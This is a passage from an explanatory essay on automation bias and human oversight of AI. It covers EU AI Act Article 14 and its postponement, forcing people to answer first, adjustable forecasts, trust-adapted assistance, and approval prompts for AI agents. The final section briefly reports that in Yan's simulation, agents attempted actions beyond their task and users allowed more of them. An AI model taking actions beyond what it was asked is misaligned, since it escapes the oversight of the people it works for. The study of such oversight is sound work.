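Override rates can't settle this disagreement, because they could be equally low whether people were delegating sensibly or losing control. A better test would be to take an assistant away from randomly chosen users for a month, see how well they decide alone, and ask whether they still agree with the choices they made with its help.

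### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and interpret its output correctly, as well as override or stop it.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities. If each person catches half of the false matches, two people working independently catch 75%, but if both find the same faces difficult, the second catches far fewer of the false matches the first missed.

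Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Certain regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
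| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The same regulation weakened a rule on training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

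Article 14 probably won't apply to most everyday suggestions, such as routes and autocorrections. Under the new regulation, software meant only to assist users or add convenience doesn't count as having a safety function.

Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch. It requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) fear that companies will treat this as a duty to include a warning. They argue that courts and regulators should require measures that reduce the bias.

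The provider can't do this alone, because it controls the interface but the organization using the system controls workload and training. Article 26 requires that organization to choose competent overseers and support them, but doesn't mention automation bias.

Automation bias is also hard to prove. One bad decision isn't enough, and people may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which falls short of the 80% required by the provider's own fairness rule. A manager who accepts the list may not have checked it, or may have checked it and judged it fair.

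Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may encourage people to override too much, because the law mentions automation bias but not the opposite error. An organization could guard against both errors by regularly planting wrong suggestions among right ones and recording how often its staff override each kind.

### How to compare designs

A good design raises the catch rate without raising the false override rate or taking too much time. Pay and feedback improved both rates in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but everyday apps can't usually pay their users or tell them the right answer. For other designs, the time cost is:

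Time per extra error caught = added time per suggestion ÷ (share of suggestions that are wrong × rise in catch rate)

Suppose a design adds 15 seconds to each suggestion and raises the share of wrong suggestions that people catch by 14 percentage points. Catching each extra error then takes about nine minutes of added time if 20% of suggestions are wrong, and about an hour and a half if 2% are. A design that works well with an unreliable AI in an experiment may therefore be too slow for a more accurate one.

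### Making people answer first

Some designs stop people from accepting a suggestion immediately, for example by hiding it until they have given their own answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that these designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But three such designs failed in a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

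*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong overrelied on it less often than people who saw ordinary explanations. But users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In everyday software, frustrated users can switch the feature off.

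Answering first also takes as long as doing the task without AI, so it makes little sense for something like drafting an email. It could raise the false override rate if people become attached to their first answer. And it doesn't prevent all mistakes. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments always answered first, but those with high trust still accepted some wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own.

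### Letting people adjust a forecast

In a 2016 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied the opposite problem, in which people reject an algorithm that would help them. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. They could use a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers assigned them to one of four conditions:

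- use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all
- use the model and adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or not use it
- use the model and change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, or not use it
- see all the model's forecasts and use them as much as they liked.

People were much more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In a third, people who could make changes were more satisfied and more likely to use an algorithm again.

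A log that counted each adjustment as an override would show people overriding the model more, although they were relying on it more.

Letting people adjust a model's estimates only slightly is better for reducing false overrides than for catching serious errors. If an estimate is wrong by 40 percentiles, someone who can adjust it by only 10 can't fix it. The results also suggest that a company could make people more willing to accept its suggestions by giving them just a little real control.

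### Adapting help to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that changed its behaviour according to how much people said they trusted it. The assistant gave reasons for its next answer if a person's last trust rating was below 5 out of 10, and reasons why that answer might be wrong if the rating was above 8. In most of the experiments, each condition had either 30 people answering science questions or 20 doctors making diagnoses.

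The table shows the results for science questions with a real language model, with 30 people in each group. It covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

| Result | No extra help | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden when trust was high | 44% | 58% |
| Right answers overridden when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Final answers that were right when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

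Giving reasons every time was less useful. Doctors who always saw reasons supporting the AI's diagnosis made less accurate decisions than those who saw none. Reasons for doubt also helped less when people saw them every time, perhaps because they stopped reading them carefully.

The researchers also tried delays without any explanation. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed. Showing people with low trust an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds didn't help, and the message was false because the AI wasn't doing any extra thinking.

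Developers of everyday apps would find this approach hard to copy because they don't know how much each user trusts the app, and Srinivasan and Thomason's estimates of trust weren't accurate enough to replace asking users directly. Companies also have more reason to reassure doubtful customers than to make confident ones doubt their product, so they might adopt only the part of the design that increases reliance.

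### Asking less often about bigger decisions

An AI agent could ask people to approve a few important decisions instead of many small ones. Someone who spends ten minutes a day on approvals can give three seconds to each of 200 commands, or two minutes to each of five plans. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, perhaps partly because they give plans more thought.

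A reasonable plan can still lead to a dangerous command, so the agent would also need to ask before doing anything that is hard to undo. For small changes that are easy to reverse, it could show people what it did and let them undo it with a tap, as Gboard does with autocorrections.

There is little evidence that asking people less often helps them catch more errors. In Yan's simulation, people who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts but allowed more of the actions that went beyond the task, although the rules may not have caused the difference. A better experiment would randomly assign people to see many prompts or few, include the same dangerous action among both groups' prompts, and also count how often each group refused safe actions.
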